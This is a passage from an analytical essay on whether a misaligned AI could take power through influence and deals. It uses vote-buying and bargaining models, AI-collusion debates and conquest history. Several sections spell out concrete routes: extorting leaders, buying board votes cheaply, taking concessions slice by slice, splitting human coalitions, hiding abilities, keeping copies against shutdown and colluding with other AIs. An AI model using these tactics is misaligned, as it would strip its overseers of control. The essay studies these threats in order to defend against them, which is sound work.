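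Other evidence suggests faster change. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used the AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. The evidence for slow change and the evidence for fast change can both be right, because advisory software spreads faster than new helicopters. An AI that sought power through people would need commanders to listen to it, but it would not need to fly the helicopters itself.

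Steckler considers an AI that threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. His evidence about equipment does little to rule this out. An AI can't steal a helicopter that needs a human crew, but the crew follows orders, and a captain usually can't tell who advised the general who gave them. The obstacle for the AI is the number of people who must obey. Soldiers can obey a stand-down order just by staying in their barracks, but almost every unit has to do so, because a single battalion that refused could still cut the power to a data centre.

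An AI that gained power through contracts might also never face an army, because generals do not send troops to stop lawful contracts. Its main risk would be that officials cancel the contracts.

### Why winning an argument is not the same as having influence

Chatbots that persuade people in experiments may have less influence outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the experiments succeeded but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In the largest study he describes, conversations with language models moved people's political views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. He compares this to someone who mildly dislikes beer feeling lukewarm about it after chatting with a barman. Researchers had also paid the participants to have these conversations. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, which is difficult,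 and then change a view the person already holds, which Simon thinks is harder still.

Tadepalli also cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs a political campaign $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not make it cheap to sway public opinion. He also found little sign of AI persuasion in real elections.

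Simon's argument is strongest for a system that addresses strangers. An AI adviser inside an organisation already has its user's attention, because she started the conversation. If she asks which of three suppliers to use, she may have no settled view to change. Linch also counts long relationships and movement-building as persuasion, which an experiment with a single conversation doesn't measure.

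Trust on one subject doesn't automatically carry over to another. A director who accepts the system's choice of supplier without checking will probably look much harder at a proposal to give the system its own budget. A system seeking power would therefore have to keep to requests that looked like part of its job, and these would usually give it less power.

### Officials need others to carry out their orders

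Suppose an AI persuades a minister to give it control of the country's payment system. She needs lawyers to draft the order, accountants to release the money and engineers to grant the access. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

Those who are worried reply that a decision maker could use AI systems to replace staff who might refuse her instructions, as in Forethought's account of coups, and might not detect the systems' secret loyalties. The possibility of staff refusing becomes a weaker obstacle as organisations hand work to AI, because each job handed over removes a person who could have refused.

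AI staff could also be trained to refuse unlawful orders, as a reluctant human accountant might. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking that they do. This would help less against an AI that made only lawful requests.

### Institutions divide authority

Even a minister with an obedient staff can't overrule a court or cancel an election. To keep what it had won through her, an AI might also need the treasury, the courts and the legislature to cooperate, and each has its own reasons to resist a minister who oversteps.

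Separate institutions give much less protection if they don't judge independently. Suppose a harmful proposal needs approval from three offices, and each would miss the harm half the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same AI model, which also misses the harm half the time, the proposal passes half the time. If the model is pursuing approval of the proposal and the offices accept all its claims, the proposal always passes.

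The effect of handing over work to AI systems depends on how governments do it. Three offices that use very different models, or keep experienced human reviewers, retain much of the protection. A single contract for the whole government would probably be cheaper and easier to manage, which is a reason to expect many governments to choose one.

### Rivals have AI advisers too

Unlike the transport ministry in the earlier story, a real ministry would probably have several outside critics with capable AI systems of their own, including opposition parties and newspapers. Pressure from one side also tends to provoke the other. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes how people with a stake in a yes-or-no question lobbied its author. The harder one side pushed for yes, the harder the other argued for no. Weaker parties might also form a coalition against an AI that was becoming too strong.

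Handing work to AI may strengthen this obstacle at first, because it gives more people a capable adviser. Cotra gives two reasons to doubt that this would last. Developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so several might be severely misaligned at once, and misaligned systems might cooperate even if their goals differed. She suggests that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries could work together to disempower both governments. They would face a commitment problem of their own, though, because each would have to trust the other to share power afterwards.

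Her other reason depends less on cooperation between AI systems. The leading companies are within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, that lead could become an enormous gap in ability. Advisers from the other companies would then be of little use against the leader's system. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that outsiders could use it to defend themselves. This would help against a company that kept its best system to itself, but if that system was misaligned, buyers would get little independent advice from it.

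### People who hold power guard it

People who have spent decades acquiring authority rarely give it up lightly. In late 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not gain that authority, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision.

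Leaders may guard the right to decide much more carefully than the information they use to decide. A president who alone can order a strike might still rely on an AI system to learn what the enemy is doing and how long he has to respond. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) questions whether keeping a person in the decision process ensures real control. "Cognitive offloading" means leaving some of one's thinking to a tool. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar concerns from a hearing in Washington. An officer with no time to check a target can still refuse to approve it, but has little basis for deciding when to refuse.

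As organisations hand over more work to AI systems, people may keep all their formal authority but have less control over what happens. Some will also share power willingly if it helps them against a rival. In nonplus's estimates, an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company is one of the two most likely routes to extreme power. A leader could make the same alliance without knowing that the company's AI was misaligned.

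### People can switch the servers off

An AI might own shares, employ thousands of people and advise a cabinet. But if a few engineers can switch it off, it keeps all of this only as long as people allow it to. It would also bargain from a weak position, because whenever people were willing to switch it off, it would have almost nothing to fall back on if negotiations failed.

The weak point of this view is its reliance on human decision makers being willing to intervene. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticises optimists who rely on options that sound nice but aren't viable. It recommends asking what will happen if the world continues as it is, with no convenient miracles.

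Suppose an official thinks that leaving a misaligned system running would do 100 units of harm. If switching it off would do 5 units of harm, she should do so once she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is misaligned. If the country has come to depend on the system and switching it off would do 40 units of harm, she should wait until the chance is above 40%. A cautious system could avoid giving her that much reason for suspicion. Handing over more work to AI systems therefore makes the ability to switch them off a weaker check on them, unless organisations pay for backups that limit the disruption. Switching a system off also achieves less if it has copies on servers elsewhere.

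Even at 40 units, the switch would limit what the system could do. Open defiance might raise the official's estimate to nearly 100%, so the system could keep its gains only by behaving in ways people would tolerate. They might tolerate the traffic system's odd road closures, but they would be much less likely to tolerate an open seizure of power.

### Whether the obstacles would fail together

Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one obstacle to military takeover, but he thinks the worst outcomes are improbable because many unlikely things would have to happen together. The same reasoning seems to apply to influence. If each of the five obstacles above had an independent 30% chance of failing, all five would fail about 0.24% of the time.

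But several of these obstacles weaken when organisations hand work to AI. Suppose there is a 25% chance that organisations hand over nearly everything, and that each obstacle has a 90% chance of failing if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each obstacle still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but all five now fail about 15% of the time, roughly 60 times as often as if they failed independently. These numbers are invented, but they show why sceptics need a reason to think that the obstacles would not fail together, and not just a count of them.

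Steckler argues that physical bottlenecks would slow the handover of control to AI, and that people would become more alert to the risks in the meantime. The handover may also be uneven. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI performs well where institutions provide suitable conditions, which war often lacks. People are therefore more likely to keep control of combat than of budgets, purchasing and staff work. An AI seeking influence might be satisfied with those administrative tasks, but people who still commanded the army would have a way to take them back.

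Steckler would prefer that safety advocates focus on the present dangers of poorly controlled AI, especially in the military. He expects officials to take these more seriously than stories of takeover, and thinks many of the remedies would help with both.

### The facts on which the views divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could divide people. If factions would rather accept an AI's help than lose to their human rivals, it could find allies even while most people opposed it. But if factions reliably unite against it once it becomes too strong, sceptics have good reason to expect that people could take back what it had gained.

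Historical cases can at least test the claim that influence rarely becomes control, although an AI differs in many ways from a trading company or a foreign adviser. They can show how often outsiders have turned trade, advice and alliances into rule, and how much those outsiders relied on force to do it. Cases in which local people threw the outsiders out matter as much as the famous successes.

The two views also differ in how much skill the AI would need. To gain power through allies, an AI would have to bargain and persuade well over months or years, with people who had reason to be wary. The losses in Mohseni's model require less skill, because an AI that people depended on could get good terms even if it were a mediocre negotiator. Poor results in bargaining experiments would therefore count more against the view that an AI could gain power through allies than against Mohseni's.

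Finally, AI systems may be able to gain influence but not try to. An AI that asks for more computing power because its task needs it behaves very differently from one that seeks as much as it can get. If systems rarely seek as much as they can get when they have a real opportunity, people could still lose power by depending on AI, but they would have much less reason to fear that an AI was working to make them dependent.

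## Whether people could be played off against one another

A group whose members all oppose something can still end up agreeing to it, because each of them decides separately. So people may not unite against an AI that grows too strong, though sceptics expect them to. Economists and political scientists have worked out how this happens and how a group can prevent it. They wrote about lobbyists, states and juntas, so their results apply to AI only where the same assumptions hold.

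### Buying a vote that every voter opposes

Suppose a company's board of five decides by majority whether to give an AI system control of the company's bank accounts. Each member would lose 100 if the measure passed. An outsider wants it to pass and privately promises each member 101 for a decisive yes vote and 1 for any other yes vote. A yes vote is decisive if the measure would have failed without it.

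What one member gets depends on how many of the other four vote yes:

| Other members voting yes | She votes yes | She votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Measure fails, she gets 1 | Measure fails, she gets 0 |
| 2 | Measure passes, she gets 101 − 100 = 1 | Measure fails, she gets 0 |
| 3 or 4 | Measure passes, she gets 1 − 100 = −99 | Measure passes, she gets −100 |

Voting yes leaves her better off by 1 in every row, so she doesn't need to guess what the others will do. The same is true of the other members, so all five vote yes. No vote is decisive, because the measure would still have passed 4–1 if any one member had voted no. The outsider pays 5 in total, and the members lose 500.

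Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, proved that this works on a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. A single person with sole authority would have wanted at least 100 to accept the same loss, so buying the board costs far less than buying one member who could decide alone. Dal Bó thinks this may help explain why political influence often seems cheap. He cites American data on some interest groups that received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent, although some of the groups might have received those benefits anyway.

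Talking to one another would not protect the board members. If all five met beforehand and agreed to vote no, each would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement. The scheme works whether or not the members know about one another's offers. However, the outsider has to see how each member votes, and the members have to believe its promises. The outsider never pays anyone 101, but it would owe 303 if exactly three members voted yes.

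A cruder method is to persuade each voter that the others have already sold their votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites testimony suggesting that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this thinks his own vote won't change the verdict, so he will sell it for less. In the paper's example, each of three committee members would lose between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed, and only he knows how much. Bribes of about 0.3 each guarantee that the proposal passes, even though a member might lose three times that much.

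### What raises the price

Dal Bó's formulas give these prices for the five-member board:

| Arrangement | Price of the vote |
|---|---|
| Open votes and no other protection | 5 |
| Secret ballot | About 300 |
| Open votes, where being seen to vote yes costs a member 30 | About 150 |
| Open votes, where being seen to vote yes costs a member 200 | About 900 |
| A majority can secretly change the rule to unanimity | At most about 300 |
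| Any one member can change the rule to unanimity | About 500 |

With a secret ballot, the outsider can pay only for the result, so it has to compensate three members in full, for a total of about 300. It would have to pay about the same if it could make only offers that didn't depend on how the others voted. An outsider who stood to gain 400 would still buy the vote, even though the members would lose 500 in total.

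Open votes protect the board only if members answer to someone who is well informed and can punish them. When that pressure is weak, Dal Bó favours secrecy. When it is strong, open voting makes the board as expensive to buy as secret voting does, and also shows which members to replace. Open voting can still fail if the outsider offers something to the people the members answer to. For example, voters who have been promised a new bridge may want their representative to vote yes.

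Even with a secret ballot, the vote totals of whole groups can be visible. *Pivotal Patronage* (2009) studies politicians who reward voting precincts instead of individuals. Precincts then compete for the reward, and a voter has a reason to support the expected winner even if her vote has almost no chance of deciding the election. Similarly, an AI system that could not see how individual managers voted might give better service to the departments that supported it most.

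The members could ban such payments. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1994) argue that legislators may prefer a ban because without one they could end up taking bribes worth less than the harm they suffer by accepting them. Members could also sign a contract in advance under which anyone who votes yes pays the others 200. Such a contract can raise the price of a vote as high as they like, but it requires money and someone to enforce it. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can partly serve the same purpose by disciplining their members.

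A unanimity rule defeats the cheap scheme because every yes vote becomes decisive. It also gives every member a veto, which would make most boards unworkable. A board could limit this problem by requiring unanimity only for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as giving an AI system control of the bank accounts.

### Conceding one slice at a time

Even people who act together may give up a great deal if each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states dividing territory that also gives them military strength. In each round, one side demands a new division and the other either accepts it or fights.

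Suppose an AI makes the demands and people respond. Each side starts with half of all resources, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The resources yield 1 unit per round, and people value each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, so owning everything forever is worth 10 to them. War lowers their payoff by 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to people.

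If the AI demands an extra half a percentage point, people get 0.495 this round. They can still fight next round, which would then be worth 4.45, or about 4.005 when they discount it to the present. That also adds up to 4.5, so they have no reason to fight over the demand. The AI can ask for the same again in the next round, and after 100 rounds people have nothing left. In this version of the model, the size of each slice is

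c × (1 − δ)²

where c is what war costs people and δ is the value they place on the next round relative to the current one, here 0.5 and 0.9.

People foresee this and resist more than they would if only resources were at stake. If the resources did not affect who would win a war, the AI could take 5 percentage points at once, but no more after that. Because they do affect it, people give up only a tenth as much in each round, but no single round's loss is ever worth fighting over.

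Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning:

| Rise in the AI's chance of winning if its share grows by 10 points | What happens from an even start |
|---|---|
| 5 points | The AI's share rises towards 60% and stays there |
| 10 points | The AI gains half a point per round until people have nothing |
| 20 points | The AI gains more and more per round until people have nothing |

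In the first row, people become more willing to fight as they lose resources, because they have less to protect and are still quite likely to win. In the last row, an AI that started with less than 45% would itself have to make concessions round after round until it had very little left. If conflict between people and AI resembles the last row, people have a strong reason to act while AI systems control few resources.

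People do better to refuse when a small concession would cause a sudden jump in the AI's power. Suppose all resources are worth 10, and each side would lose 0.5 by going to war. The AI has half of the resources and a 60% chance of winning, and it wants the control room of the power grid, which is only 1% of all resources but would raise its chance of winning to 80%. People would get about 1.8 by giving up the control room and 3.5 by fighting, so they refuse. The AI then expects 5.5 from fighting and 5 from leaving things as they are, so it fights. If its chance of winning were only 50%, it would leave things as they are. Powell sees this as the same mechanism that leads a declining side to start a preventive war.

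Fearon's model treats each side as a single player with full information. A divided side would probably concede faster, because the official who approves a request may have left by the time its consequences arrive. For example, if people valued each round only 70% as much as the one before, the slices would be 4.5 points each and people would lose everything in 12 rounds. The model also doesn't include anything like a company revoking a permission.

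### How fear of being next can hold a group together

In a theory of coalitions that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin published in 2008, the lack of binding agreements can protect the weak, whereas in the previous models it makes a group look helpless. Each player has a fixed strength, and a group can remove everyone else if it has more than half of the remaining players' total strength. The survivors share the gains in proportion to their strength, but any of them may later turn on the others.

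Suppose four players have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can't win alone, because it has less than half the total strength. It could win with one or two allies, but it would then be stronger than those allies combined and could remove them too. The weaker players can foresee this, so none of them joins it. Together the three of them have a strength of 12, so they can remove the strongest.

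The three players would not turn on one another. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker player in any pair would therefore refuse to take part, and all three would stay together.

If the strongest player is an AI and the others are human factions, this supports the sceptics' view that people would unite. But the AI could break up the coalition in several ways:

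- It could grow stronger than 12, after which it would need no ally.
- It could bind itself to spare an ally. Together with the player of strength 3 it would have 13, which is enough to win.
- It could strengthen one of the factions. If it raised the faction of strength 5 to 8, the other two could no longer trust that faction, because 8 is more than 3 and 4 combined. The stable winning group would then be the AI, the strengthened faction and the faction of strength 3.
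- It could weaken itself. If it permanently cut its strength to 4.5, the factions of strength 3 and 4 would rather join it than the faction of strength 5, because they would get a larger share of the gains.

The third of these resembles Kokotajlo's story, in which one human faction gets AI advisers and the others don't. The advisers don't need to deceive anyone or promise anything about the future, because their help alone makes the faction's old partners afraid of it. Giving every faction the same help would avoid this, which is an argument for making capable systems widely available.

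In a later version of the theory, Acemoglu and colleagues find that members of a junta may reduce their own strength to stay in the ruling group. An AI that sought power this way would have to accept limits that people could check. An AI that hid its abilities, as in Mohseni's model, might get the same result without giving anything up.

Binding agreements among people could also make their coalition smaller. Once the strongest player was gone, the factions of strength 3 and 4 could sign an enforceable pact and throw out the third. Acemoglu and colleagues find that ruling coalitions are smaller in democracies than in non-democracies for a similar reason. They also find that players who care little about the future behave differently. A faction leader who needs to win this year may accept an AI's help despite the risk of being removed next.

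All these results assume that everyone agrees on how strong each player is. Nobody can measure the strength of a political party or an AI system precisely, and a mistake could change which side a faction joins. A faction that overestimated an AI's strength might surrender to it, even though the factions together could have removed it.

### What would change if the outsider were an AI

A human who wanted to bribe five board members would have to approach each of them and explain an odd offer. Dal Bó notes that it may be hard to communicate such complicated offers quickly and safely. An AI system could hold all five conversations at once, and if the members already used it for their work, nobody would find the conversations unusual. It wouldn't need money, because it could offer help with a member's own project or faster service for her department.

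A public log of these conversations would not defeat the scheme by itself, because voting yes is best for each member even if she knows about every offer. The log would help if someone read it and punished members who accepted offers. The lie that Hoffa reportedly told is a different problem. If an AI falsely told each manager that the others had already agreed, two of them could expose the lie by talking to each other.

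The AI's main difficulty would be getting people to believe its promises. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps its word, which he thinks is natural for, say, a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a good reputation. A model that its developer may replace within months has less reason to protect its reputation, and current law doesn't let it own the money it promises. The AI could make up for some distrust by promising more, since it expects never to pay for a decisive vote. A member who thought the AI had only a one-in-ten chance of paying would want a promise of about 1,000 instead of 101. But people would find it harder to believe that an AI system could keep a larger promise.

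Small favours are more credible because the AI can deliver them at once. They would work best on members who already expected the measure to pass. A rival could make counter-offers, and Dal Bó finds that influence is then no longer free. However, if entering the contest costs even a little, the rival may stay out, and the first outsider may get its way for almost nothing.

Speed matters more in Fearon's model. He assumes that people can fight over a demand before the other side can use what it has just taken. A committee that meets once a month can't do this if an AI can turn new access into new abilities overnight. Several small gains between two meetings could then add up to the kind of sudden large gain that people do better to refuse. Organisations could restore the timing that the model assumes by requiring people to review each extension of a system's access before granting another.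 This rule would also slow down useful work, so organisations would be tempted to drop it.

### Whether misaligned AI systems would side with people or one another

AI systems could also be played off against one another. The example with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10 also fits three AI systems facing people, who have strength 10. The systems could form a stable coalition to remove people, and a system that helped people instead would risk being removed next. But if people could bind themselves to spare a system that helped them, even the weakest of the three could safely change sides.

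In July 2025, the AI researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden debated whether AI systems would conspire with one another against people. They did so in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post that reproduces an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin about a scenario in which AI systems take over the world. Finnveden argued that even systems with entirely separate histories might all end up misaligned and conspire to overthrow people and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would conspire with one another rather than with some group of people. A single system that sided with people could inform on all the rest.

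Davidson thinks people have an advantage in making such deals because they can rely on legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AI systems that planned to seize power would be lying and breaking the law together, which would give each of them less reason to trust the others' promises. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the systems wouldn't need to rely on promises if they could ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. People could try to do the same for a system that helped them, but he thinks this would be difficult without a government's support, since a few individuals can't give an AI legal rights that are likely to last.

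They also disagreed about how much people would have to offer a system to inform on the others. Suppose a plot by three systems has a 60% chance of success if none of them informs, and each would then get a third of all resources. Joining the plot gives a system 20% on average. If people offer an informer 5%, and the system thinks they are 80% likely to hand it over, informing gives it 4% on average. A system that values every extra unit of resources equally joins the plot unless people offer more than 25%. But a system that could be fully satisfied with 5% informs, because that gives it an 80% chance of getting enough rather than a 60% chance.

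Davidson pointed out that a handful of people could make an offer that small without everyone's agreement. Finnveden was mainly worried about resource-hungry systems. He thought people were less than 50% likely to make a large enough offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might not.

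An informer would also have to convince people that it was telling the truth. Finnveden expects that, once AI systems reach some level of capability, people could not judge which systems were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave people in charge. Davidson suggested that some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself to outside computers. He conceded that plotters might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, although this would rule out some of their simpler options.

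Davidson's argument is the more convincing one for systems not far above human ability. Such systems would need simpler plans, and people could check much of what an informer told them. The argument weakens as systems become more capable, unless people make offers early and build a record of honoring them.

Sergey is more optimistic about variety. He argues in *LessDoom* that AI systems with different designs and training could monitor one another, and that a system attempting a takeover would need all the others to be misaligned in the same way. But as Cotra notes, misaligned systems might cooperate even if their goals differed. Variety would help mainly by making it more likely that at least one system had modest goals or was aligned. If each of three systems independently had a 30% chance of being willing to inform, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was. If all three had learned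 the same attitudes from similar training, the figure could be as low as 30%.

Finnveden suggested that a government could have several companies supply the AI for different military units. Kokotajlo doubted that the United States would do this in the scenario he had helped write. He argued that it would slow the country down in a race with China, and that officials would already have decided that the leading company's systems were aligned. Those systems would also be superhuman at politics and would lobby for the arrangement they preferred.

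## What history shows about gaining power by diplomacy and trade

The models of divided groups show how an outsider could play people off against one another, but not how often anyone has done it. As evidence that it can happen, Kokotajlo cites three commanders of the early 1500s: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean.

### Three small forces

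Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, by Kokotajlo's count. HistoryNet lists 553 soldiers, 110 sailors and 16 horses, and says he never commanded more than 1,300 Spaniards. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city's people rose up and drove the Spaniards out. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and captured the city.

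Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war and had roughly 80,000 warriors, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*. Pizarro seized him in an ambush, collected a huge ransom, killed him anyway and then ruled through puppet emperors. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers but took several ports from rulers who sometimes had more cannon.

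In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The Spaniards had better weapons, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. For example, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

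In the discussion after that talk, he wrote that he would have expected such forces to beat an enemy perhaps ten times their size, yet they beat empires about ten thousand times their size. That comparison leaves out the allies. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the historian Matthew Restall, says that fewer than 1% of the people who attacked Tenochtitlan were Spanish. Cortés's side was about as large as the Aztecs', so its victory is not very surprising. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards, such a small part of the winning side, eventually gained the most.

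### What the allies thought they were joining

The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them and supplied food, shelter and tens of thousands of warriors. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, explains that this seemed a reasonable choice because victorious powers in the region usually demanded tribute but left their subjects' politics and religion alone. The allies expected similar treatment from Spain, but Spain began to impose direct rule.

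They had misjudged what kind of power they were helping, and the first two years of the alliance would not have made the mistake obvious. An official who gives an AI system more access in return for its help could make a similar mistake if she thinks of the system as a contractor.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Tlaxcala lost its autonomy more slowly and less completely than this suggests. It kept some autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, helped Spain conquer other regions, and sent a historian to remind the king of its loyalty.

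Cortés's allies were also quick to reconsider their support. Tens of thousands went home after the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards in late June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple. They came back in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city. After it fell, Tlaxcala and another local state, Tetzcoco, were the powers best placed to dominate the region, and the Spaniards spent another 26 years fighting in and around the former empire. Kokotajlo's statement that Cortés "ruled the place" after two years is therefore too strong. He asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own quarrels and ended up dominant. But in 1521 the rulers of Tlaxcala could reasonably have thought they had used Cortés to destroy their old enemy.

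Pizarro depended more on deception. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) describes the capture of Atahualpa as a violent betrayal of continuing negotiations rather than a battle. Pizarro's envoys had offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa offered them maize beer, which Inca rulers used to mark strangers as their subjects. He came to the meeting the next day with an unarmed bodyguard. The Spaniards had hidden cavalry in the buildings around the square.

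Covey's account supports Kokotajlo's point about experience. Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525 and won concessions for his release, so Pizarro's men knew how valuable a royal hostage could be. But they were also lucky that their hostage, Atahualpa, had rebelled against his brother, the recognised emperor. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro could crown a prince whom the Inca nobility accepted. Mumford (2022), reviewing Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, calls the conquest a combination of brutal violence and negotiation. Pizarro used promises to bring Atahualpa within reach, but he could not have captured him without soldiers.

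Scammell's *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (1980) argues that in Asia, too, Europeans succeeded largely by exploiting divisions in local societies and securing local aid. Albuquerque pressed everyone from dancing girls to mercenaries into service at Goa, which became the capital of Portuguese India.

Albuquerque achieved less than the other two. Kokotajlo says that by 1513 Albuquerque had completed a plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the ocean, but that same year he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority. They deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and dominated the sea partly because rulers whose wealth came from land cared little about it. A New York Journal of Books review of the book adds that small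 expeditions and trading companies led the expansion and relied on cultivating local allies. Albuquerque's ports are good evidence that a small force can hold a valuable niche, but they do little to show that it can take over the surrounding states.

### Whether disease and civil war did the work

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, raised the main objection to Kokotajlo's argument, which concerns disease. Diseases from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, including rulers and commanders. Barnett argued that a state that loses most of its people also loses the ability to coordinate its defence. The Inca civil war may have begun because an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir.

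Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if the Aztecs and Incas had lost 90% of their strength, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. At first he accepted the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", and noted that such times are common, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests.

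For Mexico, the dates partly support him. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) dates the arrival of smallpox to April or May 1520 and its spread to Tenochtitlan to September or October. By then Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala, taken the emperor hostage and lost the city. But the epidemic struck while he was recovering from that defeat. It killed Cuitlahuac, the new emperor who had driven him out, after a reign of only 80 days. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns before Cortés began winning them over one by one.

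The disease also killed rulers on Cortés's side, and he appointed their successors. McCaa thinks the death rate was far higher than in European outbreaks but lower than the half that some accounts give. He quotes a military history that calls the victory "more political than military" and attributes it to the deaths of two Aztec kings and to the native troops who joined Cortés. Disease made Cortés's diplomacy more effective, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

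The evidence for smallpox in Peru is weaker. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for the disease there before 1558 thin and contradictory. In July 2026, scientists published the first direct molecular evidence that Europeans brought the virus to the Americas, from the bones of two people in what is now northern Chile (Smithsonian Magazine, *Smallpox DNA Hidden for Centuries in Mummies Found in Chile*). But CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* dates material from the burial site to between 1320 and 1680, so the discovery does not show that smallpox arrived before Pizarro. Historians do agree that he arrived during or just after a civil war and made allies among Atahualpa's enemies.

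Disease probably mattered more for keeping power than for gaining it. Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the Andean population fell by about half in roughly 30 years. He blames forced labour, hunger and violence, as well as disease, for the wider collapse. More settlers kept arriving while the Spaniards' former allies were dying. Kokotajlo is right that the first alliances and hostage-taking did not require an epidemic. But an AI that won allies in a healthy society would still have to deal with all of them a generation later, and they might want their power back.

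### How a trading company came to tax Bengal

The English East India Company's rise in Bengal, then one of the richest provinces in India, is the closest historical case to gaining power through deals. The Company had traded there for over a century when Siraj ud-Daulah, Bengal's nawab, or ruler, captured its settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, helped retake it, then learned that some of the nawab's bankers and generals wanted him gone.

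Clive secretly agreed with one of those generals, Mir Jafar, that the Company would help make him nawab in return for a large payment. In June 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 Company troops, most of them Indian, met the reigning nawab's army of around 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded much of that army and kept their men out of the fight. About twenty Company soldiers died. The Company gained some £2.5 million, and Clive received another £234,000.

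A merchant called Omichund, who knew about the plot, demanded a large share of the treasure for his silence. Clive prepared two versions of the treaty and showed Omichund the false one, which promised him the money. Omichund learned after the battle that he would get nothing.

Mir Jafar had promised more than his treasury held, so he began his reign in debt to the Company whose soldiers protected him. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenues of three districts in return. Mir Qasim then tried to regain his independence. He moved his capital further from Calcutta, trained a new army and abolished customs duties for all traders, which removed the advantage the Company's men had from avoiding those duties. War followed in 1763, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. The next year it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies at Buxar, including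 the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of Bengal.

In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected the following to happen to the money each year:

| Item | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| Taxes collected | 25.0 |
| Company's civil and military costs | −6.0 |
| Allowance for the nawab | −4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | −2.6 |
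| Left for the Company | 12.2 |

The emperor had received little from Bengal for years, so 2.6 million rupees was better than what he could expect without a deal. In exchange, he gave up a right he could no longer enforce. The nawab kept his title and Indian officials kept collecting the taxes until 1772, so a list of officeholders would hardly have shown that control of the province had changed.

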